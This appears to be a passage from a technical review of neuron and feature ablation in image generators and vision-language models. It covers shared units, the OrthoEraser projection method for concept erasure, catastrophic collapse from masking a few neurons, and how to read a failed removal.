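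To check whether the damage came simply from disturbing six blocks instead of one, Kousar and Zia added disturbances of the same size with the channels shuffled, so that they no longer matched what the blocks had computed. With the same shuffle for all blocks in a stage, disturbing the six attention blocks lowered accuracy by 7.8 points. Most of the damage therefore depends on what the blocks compute, and the blocks seem to make up for one another when one is disturbed. But the experiment disturbs whole blocks, each with many channels, and measures general accuracy, not the loss of an object. It also doesn't show any block changing its output to compensate, since existing redundancy would produce the same result.

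Direct evidence of self-repair comes from language models, and nobody seems to have demonstrated it for the units that produce an object in an image generator. Self-repair might partly explain why tables and chairs are hard to remove from conference rooms, but so might ablating too few units. If a generator does compensate, the remedy would be to ablate the compensating units too, even if they are in a later layer.

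### Other objects disappear too

Removing one object can damage others that share its units. Fong and Vedaldi found that unit 66 in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. Ablating it to remove sheep would probably affect horses and cows too. Sharing is even more common in the first layer, where about 15% of units were each the best match for at least 20 concepts in the outlining task.

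The learned weights can also help predict such damage before ablation. Each concept has a list of weights, one per unit, and two concepts that rely on the same units have similar lists. On a scale where 1 means the lists point in the same direction, "dog" scored 0.81 with "cat" and 0.73 with "horse", while "wheel" scored 0.86 with "bicycle". Cats and horses would therefore be the first objects to check after removing dogs, and bicycles the first after removing wheels. In *ConceptPrune*, related dog breeds vanished along with the springer, which fits this prediction, although that was a different kind of network. To confirm that shared units are the cause, one can restore the suspected units and see whether the other objects return.

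The simplest remedy is to avoid ablating units that rank high for objects worth keeping, but the units left to ablate may be too few to remove the target. Xiahou and colleagues argue that selecting neurons is too coarse in any case, because one neuron can serve several concepts. Their main evidence is that existing erasure methods reduce image quality, which could have other causes.

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OrthoEraser*, try to protect what the target shares with other content. They use a sparse autoencoder on a layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and first choose the features that are more active for the target than for matched prompts without it. Then they look for harmless features coupled to these:

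1. Take an activation *h* from a prompt with the target, and encode it as feature values *z*.
2. Subtract the target features' contribution from *h*.
3. Encode the result again, giving new feature values *z*′.
4. For every other feature *j*, compute the average change |*zⱼ* − *zⱼ*′| over many prompts.

The features that change most are the coupled ones. Shi and colleagues then remove from the target's contribution *d* any part that lies along their directions:

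*d** = (*I* − *P*)*d*,

where *I* leaves a vector unchanged and *P* keeps only the part within the space of the coupled directions. Finally, they subtract a multiple of *d** from the activation.

Suppose the tree features contribute (3, 4) and a coupled hedge feature has the direction (1, 0). Ordinary ablation subtracts (3, 4), which also takes 3 from the hedge signal. The projection subtracts only (0, 4), which leaves the hedge signal unchanged but also leaves part of the tree's contribution. This may be why Shi and colleagues had to subtract three times *d** to remove their target reliably. If the tree features contributed (4.9, 1) instead, the projection would subtract only (0, 1), a fifth of the original length. Projection can't remove the tree signal and preserve the hedge signal when their directions are almost the same.

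Shi and colleagues tested the method on nudity and violence rather than on objects. On prompts that often led to nudity, a detector flagged 646 body parts in the original model's pictures:

| Intervention | Detections | CLIP score on ordinary captions | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 646 | 31.34 | – |
| Suppress the target features | 17 | 30.87 | 16.64 |
| Suppress only the coupled features | 604 | 29.95 | 25.86 |
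| Projection | 5 | 31.33 | 1.15 |

Suppressing only the coupled features had little effect on the target but harmed ordinary pictures the most, so the search found features that other content depends on. In a separate test, suppressing the same number of random features left 598 detections.

The benefit of the projection is harder to judge. The figures for suppressing the target features are identical to those that Shi and colleagues report for an earlier method, SNCE, so the comparison may be between two different methods rather than the same method with and without the projection. The very low FID could also be partly because the target features are rarely active on ordinary captions, which leaves little to subtract. Running OrthoEraser with *P* set to zero and everything else the same would show how much the projection contributes.

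The search for coupled features measures changes in the code of only one layer, but the damage to the picture depends on the layers after it. A feature may also change because it is part of the target. If the researcher selects foliage but misses bark, bark could end up on the protected list and help keep the tree in the picture. It would be sensible to check what each coupled feature represents before protecting it.

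### The whole model breaks

Some units are necessary for nearly everything a model does. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* tested InstructBLIP and LLaVA, another model that describes images in words. The study masked more and more neurons in one component at a time, starting with those it ranked as most important. For pictures of dogs, the models failed after this many:

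| Component | LLaVA | InstructBLIP | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, inner feed-forward neurons | 5 | 3,100 | collapse |
| Language model, feed-forward outputs | 4 | 2,400 | collapse |
| Module connecting vision and language | 3,500 (85%) | 70 (0.8%) | wrong description |
| Vision encoder | 17,500 (18%) | 20,000 (8%) | wrong description |

A collapsed model produced empty or repetitive output, even when given only text. When the vision encoder was damaged, the models still wrote fluently, but their descriptions no longer matched the picture. This happened after ablating 17% to 30% of the encoder's neurons in LLaVA and 8% to 26% in InstructBLIP, depending on the object.

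The four or five critical neurons in LLaVA were the same for all ten objects tested, so they are clearly not specific to dogs. The study ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation strength alone, without comparing pictures with and without the object, so neurons that are always strongly active ranked high. Masking the same number of random neurons in the language models had a negligible effect, which shows that the selected neurons are important but doesn't show what they are important for.

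Image classifiers can also have critical units. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* reports that removing the tenth of units with the largest weights from two ResNets reduced their accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 10%, which is chance. Twenty rounds of retraining did not restore their accuracy, but the networks recovered from the loss of any other tenth.

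If ablating dog units breaks a model, the first test is to run the same ablation on inputs without dogs. Damage on those inputs suggests that some of the units have a general function, and restoring the units one at a time can show which ones. The remedy is to rank units by the difference between inputs with and without the object, and to exclude units that rank near the top for every object. Repeating the ablation with mean values instead of zeros tests whether abnormal values from zeroing caused the breakdown. The shuffled disturbances that Kousar and Zia used would also help, because if they break the model just as badly, the layer is probably fragile to any change of that size.

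### The pictures are clean but traces remain

A model can still encode a concept that no longer appears in any test picture. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes between guiding generation away from a concept and destroying the model's knowledge of it. Audits such as *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) now test edited models for traces of the erased concept. Ablation at run time leaves all the weights in place, so a researcher who uses it should claim only that the concept is gone from the pictures tested.

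### What a failed removal shows

If trees remain after 20 units are ablated, the generator can draw those trees without the units, at least with the chosen replacement value and the rest of the network intact. The units may still help draw trees in every ordinary picture. Other parts of the network may take over only when the units are ablated, or an opposing effect may hide part of the units' contribution.

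A claim that the units play no part needs more support. Inserting them should add no trees, and ablating them should still make no difference once the other known tree units are off. The measurement must also be precise enough to detect an effect. Kousar and Zia treated an average effect as negligible only if its whole 90% confidence interval lay within 0.10 points of zero. For trees, a researcher could decide in advance that a change of less than one percentage point in tree area doesn't matter, and then generate enough images to make the interval narrow enough to fit within that range.

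The 46.7% of tree area that survived ablation in the church generator does not measure how much of the trees the other 492 units produce. If both groups of units contribute to the same trees, ablating the other tree units instead might remove 80% of the tree area, and the two removals would add up to more than 100%.
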